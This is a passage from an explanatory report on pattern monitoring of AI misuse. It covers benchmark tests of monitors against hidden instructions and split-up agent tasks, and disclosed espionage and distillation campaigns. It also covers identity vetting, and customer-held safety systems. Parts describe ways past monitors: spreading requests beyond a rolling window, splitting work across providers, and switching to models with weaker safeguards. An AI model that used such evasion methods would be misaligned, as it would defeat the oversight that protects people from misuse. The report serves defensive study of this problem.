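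| Reads everything so far, judges the whole conversation | 96% | 17% | No usable threshold | No usable threshold |
| Reads everything so far, judges the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
| Picks out suspicious passages, then scores them | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

Reading the history raised detection of split-up tasks from 78% to about 95%, which is good evidence for pattern monitoring. A monitor's accuracy depends as much on what it judges as on how much it reads. The monitor that judged the whole conversation never got below a 63% false alarm rate on hidden instructions. In that part of the test, the harmless traces also contain the hidden instruction, but the agent ignores it. A monitor can distinguish these from harmful traces if it judges what the agent is doing, but it will flag both if it looks for alarming text.

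Refusals caused similar trouble. The researchers changed harmful traces so that the agent refused at its first harmful step. On nine of the ten models that ran it, the monitor that judged the whole conversation still flagged 82% to 99% of the changed traces. Monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% on most models. Whether these flags are errors depends on what the alarm is for. If the aim is to stop harm, they are errors, because the agent refused before doing any. But a developer looking for people with bad intentions may want to know about a user who spent an hour leading an agent towards fraud before it refused.

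The timeliness figures make the monitors look worse than they are. Nearly all the untimely alarms came early. Of the 21 the researchers examined, 18 concerned preparation, such as drafting a forged document, which the benchmark deliberately doesn't count as harm. Two concerned steps that were already harmful, and one was a plain mistake. However, the researchers chose the table's thresholds using the same traces they tested on. With a threshold fixed beforehand, the share of timely alarms for the monitor that judges the latest action fell from 43% to 21%, while its detection rate hardly changed.

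The false alarm rate is the bigger worry, because 10% is 200 times the rate at which Anthropic's CBRN system flagged live traffic. If one task in a million is harmful, a monitor with a 10% false alarm rate raises about 100,000 false alarms for each harmful task it catches. Pramod and colleagues chose 10% because it was the loosest common limit at which most of their monitors worked. At 2%, five of the six combinations of main monitor and attack type had no usable threshold on Gemma. The researchers caution against concluding from the results that these monitors are ready to control real traffic.

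One model also wrote all the conversations and simulated all the tools, and nobody in the main test was trying to fool the monitors. Each trace is a single conversation, so the benchmark does not test whether a monitor can connect requests sent from different accounts or in different weeks. Connecting them is the harder part of the problem, and reading more may not solve it. Pramod and colleagues cite *Distributed attacks in Persistent-State AI control* (Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland, 2026), which describes an experiment where an agent spread a hidden task over several code changes. Only a monitor that kept track of suspicion as it built up caught the agent, while monitors that were just shown more history missed it.

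### The price of rereading

Pramod and colleagues also set out a formula for what a monitor costs per trace:

Cost = κ_in × Σ ℓ(V_t) + κ_out × N × Σ ℓ(o_t)

The sums run over every point t at which the monitor checks the trace. V_t is the part of the trace it reads at that point, o_t is the verdict it writes, and ℓ is length in tokens. κ_in and κ_out are the prices per token read and per token written. N is the number of verdicts the monitor averages at each check, which was five for most models in the benchmark.

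For a trace of 70 messages with 200 tokens each, a monitor that reads each message once reads 14,000 tokens. A monitor that rereads everything so far at every message reads 200 × (1 + 2 + … + 70), or 497,000 tokens, about 35 times as many. Checking only at every tenth message cuts this to 56,000 tokens. It also cuts the number of verdicts the monitor writes from 350 to 35, but an attack could then run for nine messages before the next check.

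Rereading the whole trace at every message makes the cost grow with the square of the length, so a trace twice as long costs about four times as much to monitor. This also rules out the most obvious way to monitor a whole account, which is to reread its record at each new request. A customer that sends 10,000 requests a month at 1,000 tokens each produces 10 million tokens, but the monitor would process about 50 billion. Monitoring therefore relies on summaries, running scores and clusters, with the full text reserved for activity that already stands out.

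A developer can also cut costs by using a smaller model, since token prices differ roughly tenfold between large and small ones. This works well for split-up tasks, where a 2-billion-parameter model separated harmful from harmless traces nearly as well as much larger ones. It works less well for hidden instructions, where the same model detected 46% of attacks and a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family detected 99.8%.

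### What gave real operations away

Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, probably based in Changsha, China, targeted roughly 50 organisations, including several government agencies. Anthropic identified two of the operators as undergraduates. A lead agent divided the work among many others running in parallel, and the group saved its target lists and stolen passwords so that each session could resume where the last had stopped. The group took student data from an education company and citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency.

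Pogorelec cites this operation to show why checking requests one by one is not enough. The example fits, since an agent with a small part of the work sends requests that reveal little of the whole. But Anthropic does not disclose what first exposed the group, so the case shows that such campaigns exist but is not evidence that pattern monitoring caught this one. Anthropic also does not disclose how long the group was active, but it must have been weeks at least, because one of the group's research programmes produced more than a dozen possible new software vulnerabilities in a single month.

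An earlier espionage campaign followed a similar pattern. Anthropic reports in *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that it detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. A group it describes as Chinese and state-sponsored had targeted roughly 30 organisations and broken into a handful. According to Forrester's *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act*, the attackers misrepresented who they were and split the attack into separate tasks.

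The length of a campaign is clearer when the attackers used stolen API keys. Anthropic describes a French-speaking activist who attacked political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen keys, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. In another case, criminals used one stolen key for roughly three weeks. Both operations appeared under the names of legitimate customers. Some break-ins in the same report took only two or three hours, so a monitor that needs weeks of traffic to recognise a campaign may stop it too late to prevent the first thefts.

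In other cases, the text itself did not show the harm. A China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people, who chatted with at least 25,000 users. These invented people sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks of April 2026. The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange revealed that the users thought they were talking to humans. Anthropic banned the accounts. Most were connected to proxy networks, and Anthropic says its general checks for account abuse often disrupt such accounts.

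Anthropic learned of a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic from an outside tip rather than from its own monitoring. The tip came from All Eyes on Wagner, a research project that tracks the Russian mercenary group, and helped Anthropic start its own review. The project's reporting also independently confirmed who was involved.

### Distillation campaigns

Detecting distillation campaigns is the most visible use of pattern monitoring, because these campaigns need many requests. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. A single customer who sends it is probably analysing data, but if hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill, somebody is probably collecting training material.

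The table combines Anthropic's February and September disclosures. Each period is the time over which Anthropic counted exchanges, so the campaign may have lasted longer.

| Company named by Anthropic | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together | Over 16 million | Disclosed in February | About 24,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Over 1,500 |
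| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Over 3,500 on the busiest day |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 in one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Not given |

Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours, which few ordinary customers would do on that scale. Alibaba's system added the same instruction to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning. Such repetition is easy to find in stored text once someone knows to look for it, though Anthropic does not say this is how it discovered Alibaba's campaign.

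Anthropic detected and banned a pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, but the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to trace accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together. It can also require proof of identity from accounts that show signs of resale or of use from countries it does not serve.

These are one company's accusations against its commercial rivals. None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared that month. OpenAI and Google have also reported distillation attempts on their own models, but that does not confirm Anthropic's counts or the names it gives.

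The cases also probably make detection look better than it is, because the campaigns that come to light are the large ones. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts and measurably improves the rival model. The smallest campaign for which Anthropic has published a count, DeepSeek's in the February disclosure, involved over 150,000 exchanges, about 15 times as many.

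### The technical case for keeping the text

Developers can do some pattern monitoring without storing prompts. Payment details, account records, timing and request counts remain available under ZDR, and they provided much of the evidence linking accounts in the February distillation cases. A developer that kept only these records could still notice thousands of new accounts that share payment methods and are active at the same hours.

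It could not show what those accounts were doing, though. A company's automated product tests may look much like a distillation campaign until someone compares the prompts. For espionage and intrusion, most of the evidence is in the text. The questions about a firm's software and remote access would appear in the account data as a few ordinary requests. Anthropic defended its 30-day rule on these grounds, and OpenAI agrees that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions. The two companies at first disagreed about who should hold the records, and many customers objected to Anthropic's position.

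Retention can also protect customers who object to it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* relays the company's statement that it has seen attackers use a compromised account or key against the customer who owned it, and that it caught several such attacks only by looking across many requests over time. This is the most direct evidence that reviewing stored traffic can catch misuse that screening misses. However, the statement includes neither a detection rate nor the number of those attacks that account data alone would have revealed.

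Some people have sought out ZDR to hide their activity. The chikungunya grant application, which an Anthropic classifier blocked in May 2026, led Anthropic to a platform serving dozens of life-science researchers in countries where it does not offer Claude. Anthropic found that the platform used a ZDR service to conceal what its users were asking. The platform's developers had also used Claude outside that service, through resellers and false accounts, which is presumably how Anthropic learned so much about them. The operator was back within days of the bans, and the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners with ZDR.

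### Where the trail breaks off

A developer sees only its own traffic. The same platform sent biology questions that Claude would refuse to a competitor's model, so Anthropic and the competitor each had only part of the record. The dating-app studio used models from several companies for different jobs. Zhipu first tried to extract cybersecurity skills from Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model. When the safeguards got in the way, it switched to an older Claude model and to the leading model of another American company, whose safeguards its staff judged weaker. Stricter monitoring at one developer can therefore move misuse elsewhere as well as stop it. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other developers and cloud companies, which helps them recognise an actor that one of them has already identified. Sharing indicators helps much less when no single company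 sees enough of a pattern to notice it.

Customers can also fine-tune some models through an API, which means training them further on their own examples. Davies, Winsor and colleagues found that checking these examples one by one has fundamental limits, in research published by the UK AI Security Institute (*Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs*).

Retention periods also limit detection. If a developer deletes text after 30 days, it can't compare the text of two related requests made further apart than that. This hardly matters for distillation, because each week of a campaign looks like any other. It matters more for a slow project in which each stage happens once. Anthropic keeps flagged content and classifier scores for longer, so some of an account's history remains. But those records are most useful when a classifier found something suspicious at the time, and pattern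 monitoring is meant to catch requests that looked harmless when they arrived.

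## Can a developer know who is using its model through other companies?

To link requests, a developer has to know which ones come from the same person, and it usually doesn't know this when an integrator sends the traffic. Suppose a homework app with 50,000 students runs on a single API key, and in one week seven questions about a particular firm's software and remote-access tools arrive under that key. They deserve a closer look if one student sent all seven, but they are ordinary questions if seven students sent one each. The calculation that turned seven weak signs into odds of 1 to 457 assumes a single sender, which the developer can't check here.

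The developer also has no good way to respond to a student's misuse, because it can close only the app's account. It must tolerate the misuse, cut off all 50,000 students, or rely on the app to find the offender.

### A code for every end user

OpenAI's safety identifier, a hashed code that an integrator can attach to each request, helps with both problems because it lets OpenAI group requests by end user and suspend one user instead of the whole organisation. According to its *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI suspends a single user only after human review and warnings. The suspension lasts seven days, and an integrator that thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can ask OpenAI to end it sooner.

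Adding the code takes little programming, though the integrator has to do it separately for each API and session. Customer support takes more work. OpenAI currently cannot unblock a code, so a wrongly blocked user stays blocked unless the integrator issues them a new code. OpenAI also expects integrators to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, which is difficult if signing up takes only an email address, because a user can get a new code by signing up with a different address. For people who haven't logged in, OpenAI's *Safety best practices* suggests sending a session ID, which identifies a visit rather than a person.

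The codes work best inside a single product. OpenAI leaves the hashing to the integrator, so someone who uses two apps may well have two unrelated codes. OpenAI could connect the codes if both apps hashed the same email address in the same way, but then anyone with a list of email addresses could hash each one and find out whose code it was.

OpenAI also has to trust the integrator to send accurate codes. A legitimate business has good reason to send them, because they protect its other customers from a suspension. But a dishonest integrator can invent a new code for every request, making one heavy user look like thousands of light ones.

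### What integrators must do, and what it costs them

Developers and cloud companies also make the integrator responsible for its users. AWS, for example, holds its customers responsible for whatever their end users type into Bedrock. If AWS's systems detect a possible violation, it may email the account holder for an explanation, and it can suspend a customer who doesn't reply. AWS and the developer know from these terms who is accountable for misuse, but not who committed it.

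OpenAI advises integrators to make users log in, test their products against hostile users, have people review answers where possible, and give users a way to report problems. Asking for a credit card or an identity document reduces the risk further. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* says that developers of products that accept images should link every upload to a user. Google Cloud tells customers who use Claude to keep 30 days of prompts and answers so that they can trace misuse by their own users.

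Each of these measures costs something, even where the tool is free:

- OpenAI charges nothing for its moderation service, but the integrator has to handle the mistaken flags.
- A login screen drives away some people who only wanted to try the product, and a demand for an identity document will drive away more.
- Stored conversations help with investigations, but the integrator then has to protect them, and may have promised its own customers not to keep them.
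- Limits on what users can type or receive suit a help desk that answers from approved articles. They would ruin a coding assistant.

Most of this is advice, so the main pressure on integrators comes from the threat of suspension. A firm whose product depends on one model has nothing to sell during a seven-day suspension, while a larger firm may be able to switch to a second supplier. The threat of suspending the whole organisation gives an integrator a strong incentive to police its users, but nearly all the users affected by a suspension would be innocent. A competitor could also provoke a suspension by signing up for the product and sending forbidden requests. End-user codes reduce that danger, which is probably the best commercial reason for integrators to send them.

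### Who watches when a cloud company sells the model

When an integrator buys through a cloud reseller, whichever company processes the data monitors its use, and that company varies even within one cloud. The table shows the arrangements in late 2026. Anthropic lists the data processor for each version of Claude, and the last row is based on information from Microsoft.

| Route | Who processes prompts and answers | Who monitors stored or flagged text |
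|---|---|---|
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS, without passing text to Anthropic |
| Claude on Google Cloud, managed by Google | Google | Google, to enforce Anthropic's terms |
| Claude on Google Cloud, managed by Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude on Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Models that Microsoft sells directly on Foundry | Microsoft | Microsoft, though large managed customers can apply to change the monitoring |

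Tech Wire Asia (2026) reports that Anthropic is also the seller of Claude on Foundry, so a bank that already trusts Microsoft with its data has to assess Anthropic as well. InfoQ quotes a practitioner whose client, a large Dutch bank, won't allow Claude through Foundry because of this arrangement.

On Bedrock, by contrast, AWS has the customer's identity and the text, while Anthropic has the records of attacks on its own API and can't compare them with Bedrock traffic. Someone who splits a harmful project between Bedrock and Anthropic's API would leave part of the evidence with each company. Sharing technical indicators would help only if one company recognised its part as evidence of misuse.

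The companies also describe Bedrock's monitoring differently. AWS writes that its staff may review flagged traffic from Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. Anthropic writes in its *Cyber Verification Program* that vetted cyber access is limited on Bedrock because there is no human review there. Anthropic may mean review by its own staff, or AWS may have permission to review traffic but not yet do so in the way Anthropic wants. A customer can't tell from the documentation which explanation is right.

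On the same page, Anthropic tells Google Cloud customers with vetted cyber access to turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location they use. The companies' accounts of where retained data goes conflict, but for these customers at least, Google's account that sharing is necessary seems to be the accurate one.

### One rule on every platform

Before June 2026, a customer who disliked one platform's storage terms could often get the same Claude model on better terms elsewhere. Anthropic ended this for some of its strongest models, which it designates "Covered Models", meaning that their abilities are a large step up from earlier generations and create more risk if misused. Their prompts and answers now stay in storage for at least 30 days by default, wherever the customer buys access. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six as of November 2026, three versions each of Fable and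 Mythos.

Applying the retention rule to cloud resellers closes a loophole, since customers could otherwise avoid pattern monitoring by moving from Anthropic's own API to a reseller. But the same rule doesn't produce the same monitoring, because Anthropic's investigators can search the text stored on its own API, while only AWS can search the text stored on Bedrock.

Anthropic first tried to do that review itself. In June, AWS required Fable customers to share data with Anthropic. InfoQ reported that regulated customers would have to add Anthropic to their lists of data processors, and that some healthcare firms might need another contract to cover patient data. By November, AWS had replaced the sharing with review by its own staff. This kept customers' data within AWS, but Anthropic gave up the chance to link Bedrock accounts with accounts elsewhere.

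Integrators have to pass the retention rule on to their own customers. An integrator that has promised not to store anything can stay on an older model, renegotiate, or separate its traffic. Anthropic lets an organisation with a no-storage contract separate its traffic by turning on 30-day retention in one workspace and leaving the others unchanged. On Bedrock, AWS rejects requests from no-storage accounts to models that require retention, so an integrator can't break its promise by accident.

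Anthropic is temporarily letting eligible companies use Fable without retention, but only for their own internal applications. Some products built on Claude may also offer this option to their business customers on terms agreed with Anthropic.

End users may not know which model they are using either. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) warns that any software supplier can switch to a model as capable as Mythos overnight, before its customers have assessed the model. The law firm in the earlier example could find that its leases are being stored for 30 days because its supplier switched the model behind its contract-review tool.

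### Aggregators and unauthorised resellers

An aggregator adds another layer between a developer and the people using its model. OpenRouter, for example, passes requests from many customers to many developers through one service. A request might come from a student using an app that buys access to the model from OpenRouter, which buys it from the developer.

OpenRouter asks its customers for a stable code for each end user, includes the code in a hashed identity, and sends only the hash to developers that require one. If a customer sends no code, all its users share one identity, and a block caused by one of them can affect the whole account. This method costs little and keeps names private, but the developer can tell users apart only if every company in the chain passes the codes on.

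Unauthorised resellers have the same kind of traffic as legitimate aggregators but no reason to cooperate with the developer. They buy access under their own names or false ones and sell it to people the developer would refuse, such as users in countries it doesn't serve. A developer can look for accounts with dozens of unrelated standing instructions and languages under one key, but legitimate aggregators and popular chatbots look like that too. Links between accounts, such as shared payment methods, are better evidence, and such links exposed the distillation campaigns.

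OpenAI may permanently close accounts that break its terms by sharing API keys. Closing them achieves little if the traffic can move to new accounts, as Alibaba's did. Identity checks make each new account more expensive to set up.

### Checking identity before granting access

OpenAI announced identity checks using government documents in April 2025, according to Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model*. Most of the detailed checks now concern dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) says its Trusted Access for Cyber programme is based on the principle that advanced cyber tools should be widely available to defenders, but that how much access they get should depend on how far OpenAI can trust and verify them.

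OpenAI launched the programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks. In April it added tiers for people willing to prove that they work in cyber defence, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Approval for Daybreak Blue, one level of access, applies to a particular person or service, project, model and product. Daybreak Red, which covers specialist models, requires separate approval. Customers who want GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI puts in its highest cyber-risk category, must also list the network addresses they will send requests from.

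OpenAI's contract for trusted cybersecurity access makes resale much riskier for the customer. Customers may give access only to their own staff, according to the English-language terms in *Prašyti patikimos prieigos kibernetiniam saugumui*, the Lithuanian edition of the application form. They may not share their credentials or sell the capabilities without written consent. If someone misuses the access and a third party claims damages, the customer must cover OpenAI's losses without limit. A large bank can probably insure against this, but a five-person security firm might reasonably refuse to sign.

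Anthropic similarly offers one model in two versions. Fable, the public version, has safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, some of which are relaxed in Mythos, the version for vetted organisations. Since October 2026, Anthropic has offered three levels of vetted cyber access, which also cover its recent Opus and Sonnet models.

| Level | Work it covers | Who can apply | Users allowed | Target time for a decision |
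|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, checking reported weaknesses | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

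Published figures on how many people these programmes cover are rough. *OpenAI Scales Verified Access to GPT-5.4-Cyber for Defenders*, an outside summary of an OpenAI announcement, describes an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Anthropic began with roughly 50 partners in April 2026 and added about 150 in June, which matches the roughly 200 organisations reported in eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. Anthropic has since opened applications much more widely, so its total is probably higher now. Even so, these programmes cover a tiny part of API use.

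Customers usually start the identity check themselves. Anthropic suggests applying when Claude has blocked legitimate security work, such as an authorised penetration test. A developer can also check a customer whose account looks suspicious, for example because it shows signs of resale. Customers who don't ask for anything sensitive or raise suspicion may never have to prove who they are.

### Vetted models inside other companies' products

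Even after a developer vets an integrator, the integrator's users could still ask the model for anything. Anthropic therefore treats access for an organisation's own work separately from access for its customers, and requires another approval for each service or product.

Anthropic accepts two ways for other companies to offer the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to their customers. In a managed service, the company's staff use Claude and give the customer only finished work that they have reviewed. In a constrained product, customers can use a tool built for defence but can't direct the model or read its raw answers. Anthropic doesn't yet approve products in which customers can write their own prompts. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) gives the example of a tool that suggests patches for software vulnerabilities but doesn't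 let its user ask Mythos how to exploit them.

Limiting the output to patches reduces the developer's need to know the end user, since a stranger who can get only patches is much less dangerous than one who can prompt the model freely. But patches also reveal where the weaknesses are, and someone who submits another company's code could learn how to attack it, so the integrator still has to check that customers own the code they scan.

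A developer can also vet end users itself. Customers of the coding tool Cursor can apply to Anthropic for cyber access, then turn it on in Cursor's settings. According to Cursor's *Cyber Safeguards*, any agreement is between the customer and Anthropic, and Cursor takes on none of the obligations. Anthropic therefore knows who these users are. The integrator doesn't have to vet them, but Anthropic gains a direct relationship with the integrator's customers. Some integrators may dislike this when Anthropic sells a competing coding tool.

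### A separate, expensive door for dangerous knowledge

*Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, written by the AI safety research group Redwood Research when Claude 2 and GPT-4 were current, proposes a stricter separation for biology. A developer would remove sensitive biology, especially virology, from its main model's training data, then train a second version on that material and offer it at a separate API endpoint. Users of that endpoint would show a passport or similar document and pay perhaps five times the normal price. Several different classifiers would check the traffic, and experts would read the most suspicious exchanges. The developer would cut off anyone caught seeking a weapon and report them to the police.

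Classifiers that miss most dangerous questions could still catch someone who asks many of them. Redwood assumes that building a biological weapon takes at least 100 questions and that each has a 5% chance of being caught. The chance that all 100 get through is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so the developer would catch the user about 99.4% of the time. Human reviewers would need to read only 0.1% of all traffic.

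If 30 questions are enough, the chance of catching the user falls to about 79%, and if ten are enough, to about 40%. Redwood acknowledges that a few very good answers might be dangerous but thinks such help would probably matter less. The calculation also treats each question as an independent chance of detection. An attacker with a method that fools every classifier would keep avoiding detection, so Redwood relies on the classifiers having different weaknesses and on bans that stop people from experimenting.

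Redwood doesn't think the plan fits cybercrime, because a model that is good at programming can also help with hacking, and a developer can't remove one skill without the other. The harm also builds up differently. Redwood estimates that a developer could keep cybercrime damage below $100 million by limiting harmful requests to 100,000, whereas in biology a few hundred might be too many.

Fable and Mythos resemble this plan, but Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that the public and vetted versions are the same underlying model. Someone who defeats Fable's safeguards therefore gets much of what Mythos offers. Redwood's main model would contain little biology to extract even if its safeguards failed. However, the Frontier Model Forum warns that users can put removed material back through prompts or fine-tuning, and that models may work out dangerous facts from harmless ones.

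Anthropic also didn't charge extra for vetted access when it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at the same price. A surcharge would hardly deter an attacker. At Mythos 5.2's prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a 2,000-token question with a 1,000-token answer costs 5.6 cents. A hundred of these exchanges cost $5.60, or $28 at five times the price. A surcharge would be more useful for funding reviewers. Charging five times the price would bring in an extra 22.4 cents per question, or $224 for each exchange reviewed if experts read one in a thousand.

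### False papers, stolen accounts and honest applicants

The 99.4% figure also depends on bans being permanent. If an attacker could return under a new name after each ban, asking 100 questions would take about six identities on average. The document check therefore has to make six identities hard to get, and the threat of prosecution has to deter people from trying.

Anthropic asks individuals for a physical photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Organisations also give their registration number, and those that want Red Team Access need evidence such as a professional accreditation. Anthropic prefers sources it can check independently and usually rejects screenshots. These checks should stop a casual forger, but they are weaker against a government or criminal group that sets up a real company, hires qualified staff and waits a year. Redwood's plan was mainly a defence against small groups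 without top experts, which would find such a scheme harder to carry out.

Someone who steals an account avoids the document check, because the developer has already approved the account holder's identity. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported that individual members of the program had a September deadline to protect their accounts with a hardware-backed passkey. OpenAI later gave existing members until 1 October 2026 to get a physical security key, which a thief can't copy by stealing a password.

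Anthropic requires organisations with Defense Access to replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 they can't use long-lived keys. In the earlier cases of stolen keys, attackers used them for three weeks and for a month. A seven-day limit would have interrupted both attacks unless the attackers could also steal the replacement keys. Neither measure helps if the attacker controls an approved employee's computer.

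These protections also burden honest applicants. To get Red Team Access, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with professional certificates, and recent evidence of client work. New firms and consultants who work alone can't meet these conditions. Mistakes can also be hard to correct. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes losing approved access when a paid subscription lapsed, then repeatedly failing the identity check after subscribing again. This is one person's account, but a freelance tester in that position could lose paid work.

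For researchers in poorer countries, the price may matter as much as the paperwork. At the prices above, 20,000 questions a year cost $1,120, and a fivefold surcharge would raise this to $5,600. Redwood also suggests a fixed monthly fee for each user, which would make occasional users pay the most per question. A developer could offset these costs with research grants or lower prices for verified universities, and could accept references from known institutions in place of expensive certificates. Those alternatives take more staff time to check than a passport, and they can't help a researcher whose country the developer doesn't serve.

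## Can misuse be detected without the developer holding customers' data?

Pattern monitoring requires stored text, but the customer can store it, rather than the developer. OpenAI announced such a system in August 2026 and Anthropic announced one in September, after many business customers had objected to Anthropic storing 30 days of their prompts and answers. In both systems the customer controls the records, and software searches them for misuse.

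The software can read the same text it would on the developer's own servers, so it should recognise a pattern within one customer's traffic about equally well. Neither company appears to have published a detection rate that would confirm this.

### Anthropic's system: records in the customer's own cloud

Anthropic calls its system Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), and opened it as a public beta in November 2026. Suppose a bank uses Claude Fable under EFS, and a thief steals one of the bank's API keys. Going by Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* and Pogorelec's report on the beta, the following should happen:

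1. The thief's request reaches Claude in the usual way. Screening checks it and can block it.
2. The prompt and answer go into storage that the bank rents from a cloud company. The bank encrypts them with its own key and decides which of its staff can open them.
3. Automated systems read a "rolling window" of this traffic, a stretch of recent time that moves forward as new requests arrive. They look for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen credentials.
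4. If the thief's requests form a suspicious pattern, the software writes a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or answers. The bank's security team collects it from the bank's storage or through an API, and can feed it into the software it already uses to track alerts.
5. The team opens the original conversations, works out what happened and cancels the stolen key.

Storing the data, holding the key and excluding Anthropic's staff from review are separate options, so "using EFS" can mean different things at different companies. A customer that holds its own key gains some control. Anthropic says the customer's cloud provider logs every operation Anthropic performs with the key. If the customer disables the key, Anthropic can no longer decrypt the data within about an hour, according to *Customer-managed encryption keys*. The customer can't remove or replace a key after attaching it, and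 if it deletes the key, nobody can recover the data.

The monitor can miss an attacker who spreads his requests over more time than the rolling window covers. Suppose the earlier attacker, whose seven requests are each three times as common among attackers as among other users, sends one every five days. A 30-day window never contains more than six of them, which raise the odds that he is an attacker from one in a million to about 1 to 1,370. A seven-day window contains at most two, which raise the odds to only about 1 to 111,000. The monitor could avoid losing the earlier evidence by carrying a running score forward after the text leaves the window.

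Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic didn't disclose the window's length when it announced EFS. It was also unclear at first how long customers must keep the text. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, predicted that the 30-day requirement would stay, while The Stack reported that customers would store the data under their own retention policies. If a customer can choose a shorter period, doing so would also limit how far back the monitor can look.

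EFS customers lose some features. They can't use Anthropic's hosted agent service or run batch jobs, in which a customer submits many requests for later processing. If they use their own key, they also can't use structured outputs, which force answers into a fixed data format, on the strongest models. Other features still work but fall outside the arrangement. For example, if the bank uploads a document through Anthropic's Files API, Anthropic stores it until the bank deletes it or it expires.

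EFS may also have an exception for flagged text. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep copies once the data has reached the customer's storage. But under ordinary ZDR, Anthropic can keep flagged text for two years, and its API documentation doesn't exempt EFS from this rule. The rule may cover only older contracts, or Anthropic may save a flagged exchange before the transfer. The bank's lawyers should ask which it is.

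On Bedrock and on the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company runs EFS. AWS gives eligible Bedrock customers ZDR until 31 December 2026, after which it will retain all their traffic for up to 30 days for automated detection. It says it plans to offer customer-held keys and storage. During the transition, nobody has a stored record to search for patterns until the customer's monitoring is running.

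### OpenAI's system: an alert without the text

OpenAI's equivalent is Private Safety Processing. Customers can keep their prompts and answers on infrastructure they control. OpenAI is also developing an option to store them on its own servers, encrypted with keys that the customer holds and OpenAI's staff don't have. In either case, automated systems read related exchanges together.

If the software finds a risk, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI learns only its category and severity. OpenAI then decides whether to act against the account. In the bank's case, OpenAI's staff might see only that the account had produced a severe cyber alert. The bank would investigate using its own records, and could show OpenAI the conversations if it wanted to appeal.

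Such an alert reveals very little. If there were ten categories and four levels of severity, OpenAI could receive only 40 different messages, too few to convey what a contract or a patient record contains. It would still learn something about the customer's work, since a series of biology alerts from a drug company would suggest what kind of research the company was doing.

The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* cites a Bloomberg report that the early testers included Microsoft and Databricks. The rollout began in September, according to iXBT's *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки*, a Russian news report. OpenAI had promised a technical white paper for the same month, but no published copy has turned up. Without it, outsiders can't tell how the software gets access to the text or what prevents OpenAI's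 staff from getting access the same way.

The table compares the two designs as the companies have described them.

| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | The customer, if it chooses this option | The customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form |
| Who holds the keys | The customer, if it chooses this option | The customer |
| What the software reads | A rolling window of prompts and answers | Related prompts and answers |
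| What the developer's staff learn | The announcement mentions no report to Anthropic's staff | The category and severity of each alert |
| Who investigates | The customer's security team | The customer's security team |
| Who can suspend access | The customer can cancel its own keys; Anthropic announced no rule for suspensions based on Safety Cases | OpenAI |
| What is exempt | Features that need storage, such as uploaded files; data Anthropic must keep by law; possibly flagged sessions | Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for staff to review |

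Neither system is aimed at ordinary consumers. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system is for eligible enterprise and API customers and doesn't change consumer ChatGPT data settings.

### Is it still zero retention if software can read the records?

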